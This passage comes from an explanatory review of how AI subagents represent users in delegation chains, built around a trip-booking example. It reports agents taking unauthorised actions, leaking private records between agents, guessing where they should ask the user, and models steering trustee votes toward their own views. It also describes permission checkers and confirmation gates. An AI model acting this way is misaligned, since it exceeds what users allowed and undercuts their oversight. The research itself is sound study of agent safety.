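| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 100% | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 100% | 100% | – |

Only the 1.7B model did significantly worse with the outdated and correct notes together than with the list alone. The outdated notes had almost no effect on models of 4B and larger, provided the correct note was there too. Without the correct note, every model tested followed the outdated conclusion, even though the list in its context contradicted it. A fork is therefore riskiest when it starts before its parent has noticed the baggage fee.

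Thirty-two copies is extreme, and with a single copy the 1.7B model still did 24 points better than with the list alone. But when a parent model wrote the notes, one copy was enough to hurt the 1.7B model. The harm also depended on the outdated notes coming last. In a real conversation the correction usually comes after the mistake, which should reduce the harm. On two established sets of questions, no model had a significant net loss. All of these models are far smaller than those behind leading coding agents, so the result is mainly a warning for systems that give subagents cheap models.

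Passing on only the correct note beat full inheritance on all three datasets, by 21, 10 and 7 percentage points. But the researchers knew which note was correct, and an orchestrator would have to work that out.

### Wishes the user has withdrawn

The user can change their mind too. If they first allowed $1,200 for the trip and later cut it to $900, a copied conversation includes both figures. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure how often old requirements interfere. They turned automatically graded tasks, such as writing code or querying a database, into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. They included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

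All eight models did much worse in conversations where the user changed their mind. They completely solved 58% to 64% of the 125 tasks when given the final request in a single message, 29% to 45% in the mildest version of the conversations, and 18% to 26% in the harshest. The length of the conversations explains little of the drop. The average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 in a control with the same number of turns but no changes of mind, and 0.469 with the changes.

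Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help either, probably because a summary can keep both the old value and the new one. The researchers therefore built StateForge. After each message, it has a separate model update a list of the requirements still in force. It also removes conclusions that depended on a withdrawn requirement, then places the list just before the user's latest message. The table shows average scores for Qwen3.5-122B on conversations of medium difficulty.

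| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversation with changes | 0.367 |
| The same, with StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The same, with a perfect list | 0.549 |
| Final request in a single message | 0.778 |

Even a perfect list recovered less than half of the loss while the old conversation stayed in the context. For delegation, this favours a fresh subagent with an accurate brief over a fork, although an agent still has to write that brief. It is also unclear how much of StateForge's improvement comes from the list itself. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared the whole system with simple recaps that used as many model calls and tokens, they found no significant difference.

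Restating the user's current wishes at the end of the conversation may do much to preserve them. In a separate test with live tools, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.103 lower when the user's requirements had changed during the conversation, but the gap disappeared when the simulated user finished by restating them all. The assistant could do something similar for a fork by ending the copied conversation with "The limit is now $900, and the user hasn't approved any ticket."

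In these conversations, users change their minds far more often than most people would about a trip, and the graders check definite requirements. The benchmark doesn't include the harder case of a user who slowly warms to flying without ever withdrawing their preference for trains.

### Preferences that are present but not followed

An agent can also fail to act on a preference that is still in its context and has not been replaced or contradicted. In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) tested several memory systems on PrefEval, a set of 1,000 conversations. In each, the user states a preference and, after ten unrelated exchanges, makes a request to which it applies. An agent with the whole conversation in its context followed the preference in 3.3% of cases, hardly better than the 1.4% for an agent with no memory.

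Leto, the system the paper introduces, writes a short profile of the user between conversations and includes it in the context of every later one. With this profile, the same kind of agent followed the preference in 60.5% of cases. A rough word-matching test found the preference in 84% of the contexts Leto supplied, and the agent followed it in 64% of those. The profile therefore made the preference much more likely to affect the answer, but the agent still often failed to follow it.

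The 3.3% result for full copying came from an agent running on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On another benchmark, PERMA, the same arrangement answered 78% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the questions concerned a single area of the user's life, compared with 79% for Leto. Multiple-choice options may remind the model that a preference matters, whereas PrefEval's requests don't. The PrefEval result shows that a model can have a preference in context without using it, but provides little evidence of how often a current model would overlook the user's liking for trains.

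PrefEval comes closer to testing soft preferences than most delegation experiments do. But its grader checks only whether the answer satisfied the preference, so an agent that insisted on a train at any price would pass.

### What copying exposes

Every agent that receives the conversation also receives whatever is private in it. *PrivScope* (2026) describes this problem for an agent that handles personal data itself and delegates parts of a task to a model in the cloud. If the cloud model only has to find a dentist, it doesn't need the user's date of birth or their free afternoons from an earlier scheduling task. *PrivScope* also counts a detail as excessive if it is more specific than the job requires. Telling the booking subagent about the medical appointment would be excessive, because "after noon on Thursday" is enough.

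*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents pass on such details without being told to copy everything. In one audited workflow, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation to the user but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent. Across 1,000 scenarios, multi-agent systems leaked less in their final answers than single agents did (27.2% against 43.2%), but 68.8% of the runs had a leak in the messages between agents. This is a strict standard, because it counts any sensitive field that the task didn't require, even when both agents belong to the same company. The models also date from 2024. If agents pass on this much when they write their own messages, copying the whole conversation can only add to it.

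The receiving agent can't easily correct the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a downstream agent can't tell whether another agent included something on purpose or should have removed it. The booking subagent might reasonably assume the appointment is in its context because the hotel needs to know about it.

A filter can check each item before it goes to the next agent. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) tested two such filters, and the milder one kept 84.4% to 98.8% of an unprotected system's accuracy. That is encouraging, but filtering a copy requires deciding what to leave out, which an unfiltered copy avoids.

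A compromise would be to copy less text by including only the user's messages. In the trip example, these take up a few sentences, while the search results and the assistant's own notes fill most of the conversation. The booking subagent would then have the $900 limit in the user's own words without the outdated notes about fares. It would still learn of the appointment and have to work out which of two budgets is current. None of these experiments tested this version.

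### Passing the conversation by reference

Ordinarily, an agent must write text out again to pass it to a subagent. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents JAZ, a framework in which the agent works by writing code, and everything in its context is also a variable in that code. The agent can give a new subagent the variable that contains the agent's whole history. The subagent can then search that history with code and read only the passages it needs.

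They tested this on StuLife, a simulated academic year of 1,284 tasks, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano. When an agent's context filled up, it started a subagent to do the remaining work. Of the graded tasks, 207 required information from more than 50 tasks earlier. JAZ got 73% of these right. A version that could start subagents but had no such variables got 39%, at almost the same cost. A specialised memory system got 62% to 67% and cost three to six times as much as JAZ.

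One exam question depended on a lecture from 291 tasks earlier. In a typical JAZ run, the work had passed through 65 handoffs by the time the question came up. The agent searched the history for the names in the question, found the lecture and answered correctly on its next turn.

A variable stays the same however many agents pass it on, but in the version without variables, repeated copying corrupted the instructions. Each agent had instructions to search for lecture material during exams, keep a record of its own history, and copy these instructions word for word to its successor. After several delegations, the search and record-keeping instructions had disappeared or become badly garbled. In nearly every run, the agents eventually stopped keeping the record, so later agents had nothing to search. This agrees with Zeng's finding that weak models lose content even when told to restate a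 brief in full.

However, a reference only helps an agent that knows there is something to find. The agent in the exam was told to search and could take the subject from the question. A booking subagent given the words "book a train for Thursday" has little reason to look for a rule about approval. Searching by similarity can also miss preferences. In the PrefEval test, a system that retrieved the passages most like the request followed the user's preference in only 13.1% of cases, since a request for a hotel may look nothing like a remark about sleeping badly. Ma and colleagues similarly found that specialists who could ask about permissions never did.

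The booking subagent's brief could say, "Before you hold or buy anything, read what the user said about money and approval." The brief then only has to point to the limit, not restate it correctly. But if it points to the whole conversation, the subagent also gets access to everything private in it, even if most of it goes unread.

### Checking each action against the request

A separate checker doesn't rely on the subagent to look anything up. Xu and colleagues tested two versions on MasDrift, their benchmark of office tasks with reserved actions. In both, a separate model first reads only the user's request and the names and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a policy with one rule per tool. Each rule has a *scope* (what the tool may be used on and for whom) and a *stage* (when the user allows it). For the trip, the policy might look like this:

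| Tool | Scope | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Search trains | Trains to the event on Thursday | Now |
| Hold a ticket | One ticket, leaving after noon, under $900 | Now |
| Buy a ticket | The ticket the user has approved | After approval |
| Message the organisers | Arrival details, nothing about the appointment | After approval |
| Edit the user's profile | Outside the task | Never |

When an agent calls a tool, the system compares the call with the scope and scores it 0 for a match, 1 for uncertain and 2 for a mismatch. The stage scores 0 for now, 1 for after approval and 2 for never. The verdict is the larger of the two numbers:

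verdict = max(scope, stage)

A verdict of 0 allows the call, 1 requires the user's confirmation, and 2 denies it. Buying the right ticket too early scores max(0, 1) = 1, so the system asks the user to confirm. Buying a ticket to the wrong city scores max(2, 1) = 2, so the system denies the call.

One version, *Source*, keeps the policy outside the chain of agents and checks every call against the original. The other, *Chain*, passes the policy along with the work. At each handoff, a model writes a narrower policy for the next agent, based on the inherited policy, the subtask and the next agent's role. Ordinary code enforces a well-established principle of computer security, that delegated authority can only narrow. A new policy may add conditions to a scope or move a tool to a stricter stage, but it can't drop a condition or loosen a stage.

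The table averages over the eight multi-agent structures in the benchmark.

| Models | Tasks with an unauthorised action, no defence | The same, Source | Required calls blocked, Source | Required calls blocked, Chain | Change in completion, Source | Change in completion, Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 2.9% | 16.0% | +0.7 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
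| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 7.1% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 32.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 7.7% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 51.7% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Chain did best at preventing unauthorised actions, reducing them to at most 0.2% in every configuration, but it did so largely by stopping the work. It blocked over half of the calls the task required with Qwen3.7 Plus, and it lowered the completion rate by 36.3 percentage points with the mixed team. Source blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and increased token use by 7% to 19%, compared with 16% to 42% for Chain.

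#### Why narrowing went wrong

The model that narrows the policy doesn't have the user's original request. It has to predict which tools later agents will need, and the rule against widening prevents those agents from correcting a bad prediction. Suppose the assistant asks the travel subagent to "compare options for Thursday". A policy for comparing options might reasonably set "hold a ticket" to never. If the travel subagent later starts a booking subagent to hold the train, that subagent can't do it, even though the user asked for it. If a rule arrives damaged, the system falls back on requiring confirmation, which restricts the next agent further.

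The handoff loses information under both arrangements. Without a defence, a supervisor that leaves out a limit gives its workers too much freedom, while a supervisor using Chain gives them too little if it fails to foresee a need. Source avoids both errors because its policy doesn't pass through the handoffs.

This experiment tested one way to narrow permissions. The result might be quite different if the model that wrote each narrower policy could also read the user's request, or if a blocked agent could go back to the original policy to request a tool it needed. The experiment does show that guaranteeing permissions never widen isn't enough to preserve what the user authorised, since they can still become too narrow.

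#### What the automatic approvals hide

No real user took part in these runs. Whenever the checker required confirmation, a stand-in program approved the action. Most of the unauthorised actions that remain under Source were approved this way, so a real user would have had the chance to stop them.

Xu and colleagues therefore reanalysed the recorded runs as if the user had refused every request for confirmation. Unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% or less with every configuration. Completion fell by at most another 1.1 points with five configurations and by 5.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose requests more often concerned work the task required. Agents in a replay can't respond to a refusal by trying something else, so completion might fall less in a live system. Real users would fall between approving everything and refusing everything, and those who click "approve" without reading would get results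 close to the published figures.

The checker would not interrupt people often. It required confirmation for 1.1% to 2.7% of tool calls, or about one request for every two to four tasks, estimated from the number of calls in the undefended runs.

#### What the checker can't judge

The policy comes only from the user's words and the list of tools, so a misleading hotel page can't change it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, one misleading line caused many bad manifests. However, Xu and colleagues didn't test attacks. Like a manifest, the policy can also misstate the user's request, and every later verdict would then repeat the mistake.

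The checker judges each call separately, using a single rule, the tool's description, and the call's details. It can enforce "don't buy yet" but not the $900 limit on the whole trip, because it doesn't keep a running total.

A call can also disclose information that doesn't appear in the call itself. In one undefended MasDrift run, an agent sent an outside office a notice that contained only a draft's identifier. The draft linked customers' support tickets to the kinds of sensitive data they had exposed. If the assistant sent the organisers "draft 14" and that draft mentioned the appointment, a checker that looked only at the call would miss the disclosure.

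However, a checker could enforce the rule about the organisers without the booking subagent learning of the appointment, as long as the system didn't share the policy with the subagent. In the experiment, the defended agents' prompts included extra text about the policy, which may also explain some of the improvement.

Soft preferences fit the three verdicts no better than they fit the conditions in a manifest. All of MasDrift's tasks have explicit limits that stay the same throughout.

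### Asking the user

Some of what an agent needs isn't in the original request either. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise this by simulating the phone of one fictional person, with 26 apps and 3,051 past events. Each of its 130 tasks omits information the agent needs. In "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant, but the agent has to ask for the time and the number of guests. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but doesn't volunteer anything.

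The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got only 69.4% of the user-dependent decisions right. It got everything right in 47.7% of tasks. It decided correctly 76.3% of the time when the answer was in the history and 51.3% of the time when only the user could supply it.

The 76.3% is one of the few measurements relevant to habits such as booking quiet hotels. The habits in the benchmark were clear because the researchers edited the history wherever the evidence was weak or mixed. Each decision also had a correct value, so the agent never had to weigh a habit against a lower price.

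The seven agents rarely asked the user anything, sending between 0.08 and 0.35 messages per task, although the tasks contained an average of 0.89 details that only the user could supply. The best agent obtained about 44% of those details. In some failures, the agent never treated the missing detail as something to decide. For example, one agent was asked to book a round trip but wasn't given dates, and it kept the ones that the app had filled in. In other failures, the agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking the user in its written reasoning, then decided against it.

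Giving the agents more of the user's history helped them infer habits and avoid needless questions. But Qwen3.8-27B obtained 21.2% of the details that only the user knew when it had the full history, compared with 33.6% when it had none. Copying the whole conversation to a subagent could therefore make it less likely to ask about something the conversation doesn't settle.

#### The price of more questions

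Ning and colleagues then made two of the agents look for ambiguities and ask about them before starting work.

| Agent | Messages to the user per task | User-only details obtained | Questions that were needed | Tasks entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking when it chose to | 0.24 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking before starting | 1.37 | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
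| Qwen3.8-27B, asking when it chose to | 0.21 | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking before starting | 0.84 | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

More than half of Sonnet's questions were now irrelevant, already answered, or answerable from the history. Both agents needed about seven or eight extra messages to get one more task entirely right. That is worthwhile when buying a nonrefundable ticket, but not when making a shopping list. A user who gets too many pointless questions may also start approving things without reading them, which would undo the benefit of asking about important purchases.

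Asking early helps, as does asking about conditions rather than single cases. "May I hold any train under $520 without checking with you?" replaces a separate question about each fare. But some questions only come up during the work, such as when the 14:05 train sells out. In iPrefBench, when the user's preferred option was unavailable, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions and made more of the user-only decisions correctly. They were worse at noticing a gap when nothing stopped them from continuing.

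#### Subagents that can't reach the user

iPrefBench tested single agents with a direct line to the user. A booking subagent in a product like Claude Code has no such line. It has to stop and return its question to the travel subagent, which returns it to the assistant, which asks the user. The answer then needs a new brief at each step down. Each of these steps is another handoff, and an agent in the middle may answer the question itself. If the booking subagent asks whether $540 is acceptable, the travel subagent might reply that it probably is.

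Letting every subagent ask the user directly would avoid the relay, but it wouldn't settle when to ask. In the MasDrift run with the child's immunisation record, the only worker to ask the user was one whose brief still mentioned the nurse's review. Direct contact would also interrupt the user more often. If three subagents each sent as many messages as Sonnet did when it asked before starting, the user would get about four messages for one trip, and some would probably repeat the same question in different words.

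The assistant is better placed to collect the questions, remove duplicates and ask them together. For this to work, the booking subagent has to pass its question to the assistant instead of answering it itself, and the assistant has to pass on the user's reply in the user's own words, so that "yes, if it's refundable" doesn't get shortened to "yes".

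## What it means for a subagent to represent a user

When a subagent has to send a question up a delegation chain to the user, a fare can disappear before the answer comes back. Suppose the booking subagent has been instructed, as in the earlier sample brief, to hold one train ticket for at most $520 and not to buy it without the user's approval.

The best train costs $212 and takes five and three-quarter hours. The subagent also finds a refundable flight for $70 that takes three and a quarter hours, but the fare ends tonight. The train adds two and a half hours door to door, so the user's three-hour rule means taking the train. However, the user probably never imagined a flight this cheap, and would probably accept it if asked.

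Whether the subagent should hold the flight depends on what counts as representing the user well. There are at least four standards.

| Standard | Test | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Does the choice match what the user or the brief stated? | Hold the train |
| The user's choice | Would the user have picked this after seeing the options? | Probably hold the flight |
| The user's interests | Does this leave the user better off? | Unclear: the flight saves $142 and two and a half hours, but the user can work on the train |
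| Authority | Has anyone allowed the subagent to do this? | It may hold a train, but the brief doesn't mention flights |

A subagent can represent a user by following their instructions or by predicting what they would choose. Instructions are easier to check, but users write them before they know what the options will be. Predicting the user's choice can correct for that, although the subagent has only a short brief to predict from.

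The user's choice can also differ from their interests. A user who was counting on five hours on the train to finish a talk might still book a $70 flight and regret it that night.

A subagent's authority limits its options but doesn't determine which one is best. A train that arrives at 3 a.m. may be within that authority and still be a terrible choice. The user let the assistant hold any kind of ticket, and the assistant's brief limited the subagent to a train, so holding the flight would exceed the brief but not what the user allowed. Buying either ticket would be much worse because the user has reserved that action, and even an accurate prediction that they would approve doesn't authorize it.

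The standards suit different kinds of wishes. Instructions and authority are good standards for the $900 limit and the ban on buying. The user's likely choice is a better standard for the rail preference, which the user would give up for a large enough gain. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, says Claude should weigh several of these together, including the user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, wellbeing, and right to make decisions about their own life.

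### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated a similar choice. A *delegate* acts as the people they represent would act, while a *trustee* uses their own judgement about what is best. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to language models and quotes its most famous statement, from Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol. Burke told them that a representative owes them his judgement, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

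Burke had two main reasons. The first was that Parliament deliberates for the whole nation, so a single city shouldn't dictate how its member votes. This matters little for a booking subagent, which acts for one person. The second was that voters far from the debate would decide before hearing the arguments. This applies quite well to the trip, because the user chose the train before anyone had looked up the fares.

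However, "delegate" can mean two things. Burke argued against delegates bound by instructions, whereas the delegates in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues predict how a person would vote. A subagent bound by its instructions reserves the train, but one that predicts the user's choice probably reserves the flight.

Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), argued that both sides of the dispute were partly right. Someone does not represent people if they regularly do the opposite of what those people want, or if they exercise no judgement. On Pitkin's account, representing people means acting in their interest while remaining responsive to them. A representative may sometimes go against their wishes, but then owes them a good explanation. Pitkin also thought that authorisation alone was an inadequate account of representation, because it leaves open what the representative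 should do with the authority.

By Pitkin's standard, a subagent that departs from its instructions has to report that it did so and why. If it is told to book a train and books a flight without saying so, it fails this standard even if the user would have liked the flight.

### How votes change when a model acts as trustee

Fulay and colleagues tested the two roles on simulated votes about American policy. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional voters with varied backgrounds. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on their behalf. Some questions were about contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and others were about five topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food.

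In the delegate condition, the model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person over time. One version used a short-term and a long-term score for each option, and combined them as

*w* × short-term score + (1 − *w*) × long-term score

The vote went to the option with the higher total. A second version scored six consecutive five-year periods and gave later periods less weight, by an amount the researchers could adjust.

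The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without giving it a biography. The table shows how often votes on contested policies matched this default view. The trustee figures are for settings that weighted long-term interests heavily.

| Model or group of voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
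| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

When the models acted as trustees, judging what was best for people, the votes moved towards the models' own opinions. Average support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. The gap between Republicans and Democrats on this measure also shrank, from 73 percentage points when the models acted as delegates to 24 when they acted as trustees. The biographies were the same in both conditions, so they influenced the votes less when the models acted as trustees.

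On the topics where experts agree, trustee votes usually moved towards the expert position. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to almost 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as the benefit of trusteeship, to be weighed against the bias on contested issues. But on all five topics, the models' default views already matched the experts'. The votes could have moved because the models reasoned well about people's interests, or because they fell back on their own opinions, as they did elsewhere. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing a topic on which a model's default view is wrong.

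GPT-4o mini was an exception and agreed with the experts slightly less often as a trustee. Its scores changed with the wording of questions about modified food and tariffs, so it may have been too weak to estimate interests reliably.

The voters were also fictional, so nobody can check whether the trustee votes would have served them. All four models are now old, and voting on immigration is very different from booking a ticket. Still, a voter's biography is much like a preference summary. If the result carries over, a subagent told to do "what's best for the user" would tend to book the trip the model thinks is best, and people with unusual tastes would notice the most.

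### The case for each role

The best argument for a delegate is that users know their own tastes better than any model does, and the choice between a train and a plane is theirs to make. This argument is especially persuasive for a subagent, which has read only a few sentences about the user and has little basis for judging their interests. A delegate is also easier to correct, because a bad booking can usually be traced to a bad instruction.

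But strictly following instructions works only as well as the instructions themselves. The user didn't anticipate a $70 fare when setting the three-hour rule. A subagent also receives the assistant's version of the user's words, so if it followed that brief strictly, it would carry out any mistake in it.

One reason for a subagent to act as a trustee is that people delegate to avoid thinking about every detail. The subagent has also seen fares that the user hasn't. Fulay and colleagues add that a model tuned to immediate preferences may become sycophantic, confirming what users believe when accurate information would serve them better.

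However, the subagent knows a lot about the fares but little about the user. It can't see that they have a talk to finish or are afraid of flying. Burke's argument from distance is also weaker here. A member of Parliament couldn't consult Bristol in the middle of a debate, but a subagent can often send a question up the chain within seconds. When it can, the user gets the benefit of its judgement without giving up the decision. The argument is somewhat stronger if the user is asleep and the fare expires at midnight.

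For most bookings, a subagent should probably act as a delegate on anything the user has ruled out or reserved for their own decision, with some freedom to use its judgement among the remaining options. It can choose the 14:05 train over the 14:35 for its quieter carriage without asking for approval.

### The user or the agent that wrote the brief

A subagent takes instructions from one party and works for the benefit of another. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls the party that assigns a task the *delegator* and notes that it may differ from the principal in a delegation chain. The paper is theoretical, but the distinction is useful. The assistant is the booking subagent's delegator, while the user remains its principal.

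Under American law, a human subagent owes duties to the principal as well as to the agent who appointed them, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. By analogy, an AI assistant that delegates a flight booking is still responsible to the user if the subagent books a flight the user didn't want.

Askell and Carlsmith define principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. When an assistant talks directly to a user, that user can fit both parts of the definition, but a booking subagent takes instructions from one party and acts on behalf of another.

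#### What developers tell their models

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), when Claude briefs other copies of itself as subagents, it acts as their "operator and/or user". An operator is normally a business that builds a product on Claude, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator's messages like those of a manager it trusts within limits, so a subagent should usually follow its brief. The orchestrator should treat a subagent's output as information, even if it contains instructions.

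The passage on subagents doesn't mention the person at the top of the chain, so it leaves open what a subagent should do if the brief and that person's wishes conflict. Anthropic acknowledges that roles can be unclear in multi-agent systems and expects to give more detailed guidance.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source: OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then defaults that context can override. The model's own messages and tool results have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If a subagent's report comes back as a tool result, a line in it such as "the user has approved" can't authorise a purchase. Both companies have this rule, and Claude Code's warning header on subagent reports applies the same principle.

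Under OpenAI's ranking, a brief's authority depends on how the application labels it. If the application delivers the brief as a user message, it has a user's authority, even though a model wrote it. In a fork, a brief labelled this way that reads "buy the ticket" could override the user's own "don't buy it yet" from earlier in the conversation, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank.

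OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to the order of authority, though it mentions some small edits without describing them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while being careful about real-world effects. By that rule, the subagent could choose freely between trains but should be more careful about anything that commits the user.

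These documents describe what the companies want from their models. OpenAI says its released models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude.

### When the brief conflicts with the evidence

A subagent can sometimes tell that its brief conflicts with the user's preferences, either because it is a fork that has read the conversation or because it has a standing file of the user's general rules. But a conflict doesn't prove that the brief is wrong. If the conversation contains "don't buy yet" and the brief reads "buy the 14:05", the assistant may have dropped the rule, or the user may have approved the ticket since then.

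The harm a mistake would do can guide the subagent when its brief seems to differ from what the user wants. If the brief grants a permission the user earlier withheld, the subagent should check before acting, because it can't undo some actions, such as a nonrefundable purchase. If the brief is stricter than the user seems to want, the subagent can follow it and report what it passed up. Anthropic similarly suggests that Claude treat messages whose source it can't verify with more caution when they loosen its behaviour than when they tighten it.

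Always choosing the stricter reading also has drawbacks, as Xu and colleagues found when they tested narrowing policies. The subagent should therefore give more weight to the user's own words than to what it infers from their habits. For example, it has good reason to stop and ask if the user said "no flights" in the conversation, but not if it only knows that the user has taken the train four times.

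The subagent should hold the train ticket and immediately tell the assistant about the $70 flight, including its price, its times and when the fare ends. Askell and Carlsmith give a comparable programming example, in which Claude fixes the bug it was asked to fix and points out others without necessarily fixing them. The assistant can then ask the user about the flight or hold it, since the user let it hold tickets of any kind. The assistant also has to recognise that the offer is worth raising, and might discard it if it remembers only "prefers rail".

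### Agency loss

Economists and political scientists call the shortfall between what an agent does and what the principal would want *agency loss*. For a single choice, it is

value to the user of the option they would want − value to the user of what the agent did

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user would want the flight, in which case it is worth $150 more to them than the train. Otherwise, it is worth $100 less. The subagent can hold the train without mentioning the flight, hold the flight, or hold the train and ask. Being asked bothers the user as much as losing $5, and there is a 10% chance that the fare expires before they reply.

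| Action | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Hold the train and don't mention the flight | 0.8 × $150 = $120 |
| Hold the flight | 0.2 × $100 = $20 |
| Hold the train and ask about the flight | $5 + 0.1 × 0.8 × $150 = $17 |

Asking is slightly better than guessing and stays within the brief. Silently obeying the brief is by far the worst of the three. But this ranking depends on how bad a wrong guess would be. If the user has a serious fear of flying and would pay $600 to avoid it, the expected loss from holding the flight rises to $120, the same as from silently obeying the brief.

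The subagent doesn't cause all of this loss. If the brief had simply been "hold a train", a subagent that carried it out perfectly would still have left the user $120 worse off on average.

Agency loss is a better measure for soft preferences than for actions reserved for the user. If the subagent buys exactly the ticket the user would have approved, the formula gives a loss of zero, even though buying it without approval was a breach. The loss would reflect the breach only if the formula assigned a separate value to the user's wish to decide.

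### Trusting an agent with everything, or with one kind of decision

A user can reduce agency loss by finding a better subagent or by giving it fewer kinds of decision to make. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out how good an agent has to be in each case. It defines *universal delegation* as being willing to let the agent make any decision, because the principal never expects to do better by deciding alone.

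If the agent has exactly the same values as the principal, universal delegation requires what an earlier paper by Dorst and colleagues called *total trust*. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*,

E[*X*, given that the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*

where E is what the principal expects. If the subagent expects a flight to save at least two hours, for instance, the user must expect the same on learning this, and so on for every other question.

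The condition is harder to meet when values may differ. Suppose the user learned exactly what the subagent believes and wants. Universal delegation then requires that whenever the user would prefer one option to another, the subagent would too. A single disagreement violates this condition because universal delegation covers any decision whatever. For example, if the user would prefer a train in some situation and the subagent would prefer a flight, we can construct a decision between the two that makes a difference only in that situation. The subagent would choose the flight, and the user would have done better deciding alone.

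The proof assumes that both parties maximise expected value and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and wants. Language models often behave less consistently than this. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this inconsistency makes the problem harder, since broad trust is demanding even when the agent meets these assumptions. Their definition doesn't count the time the user saves by delegating. Saved time could make up for small disagreements about tickets, but not for disagreements about decisions with unlimited stakes.

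Delegating a known range of decisions requires much less. In one example from the paper, a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% on days when it is certain to rain and at 40% on days when it is certain not to. A principal with no information would put it at 50% every day. Suppose someone offers a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Whatever the price, the principal can let the forecaster decide whether to buy it and never expect to do worse than by deciding alone. Below 40 cents, both would buy, and above 60 cents, neither would. In between, the forecaster buys only on rainy days. The two could still disagree about some tickets, because a principal who knew about the 60% forecast would be certain of rain and willing to pay 90 cents, while the forecaster would refuse.

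To judge whether to delegate a range of decisions like this, the principal can compare expected losses. For each decision that might come up, they multiply the chance of facing it by the amount lost if the agent gets it wrong, then add up the results. If the principal and the agent would face the same decisions, delegating makes sense when the agent's total is no higher than the principal's own. An agent that wants somewhat different things can pass this test if it knows more than the principal.

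Delegation can also leave the user worse off. In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gains 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain before deciding whether to open it. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, his decisions would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob values every opened box either 4 too high or 3 too low, with equal probability, which reduces Alice's average to 1.92. She therefore does slightly better by always opening the box than by letting Bob decide. The paper's scores show a wider gap because they leave out two of Bob's correct decisions, but they support the same conclusion.

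An agent's *reach*, meaning the decisions it is in a position to make, also affects the result. A subagent that can search hundreds of fares may find options the user would have missed, so delegation can be worthwhile even if the subagent chooses imperfectly. Giving it a payment card also extends its reach, but to decisions where mistakes are much more serious.

The booking subagent's brief limits it to holding a train after noon for at most $520. Even a subagent that cared only about price could do little harm within those limits, because the user sees the ticket before paying. Allowing flights would let it hold the $70 fare, but it could then make a much larger mistake if the user is afraid of flying. The assistant could add a narrower permission to the brief, such as "If a flight beats the best train by over $100 and two hours, hold it as well and tell me straight away." The subagent could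 then hold both tickets tonight, and the user could choose between them in the morning.

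## Measuring how well a subagent represents the user

*Representativeness* is how closely a subagent's behaviour matches what the user wants, by a stated standard. The standard has to be stated because a subagent can do well by one standard and badly by another, as the $70 flight showed.

A researcher can examine the text one agent passes to the next, the actions of the last agent in the chain, or how that agent's behavior differs from that of the same model given the user's full request.

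| What it examines | Measure | Formula | Standard it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
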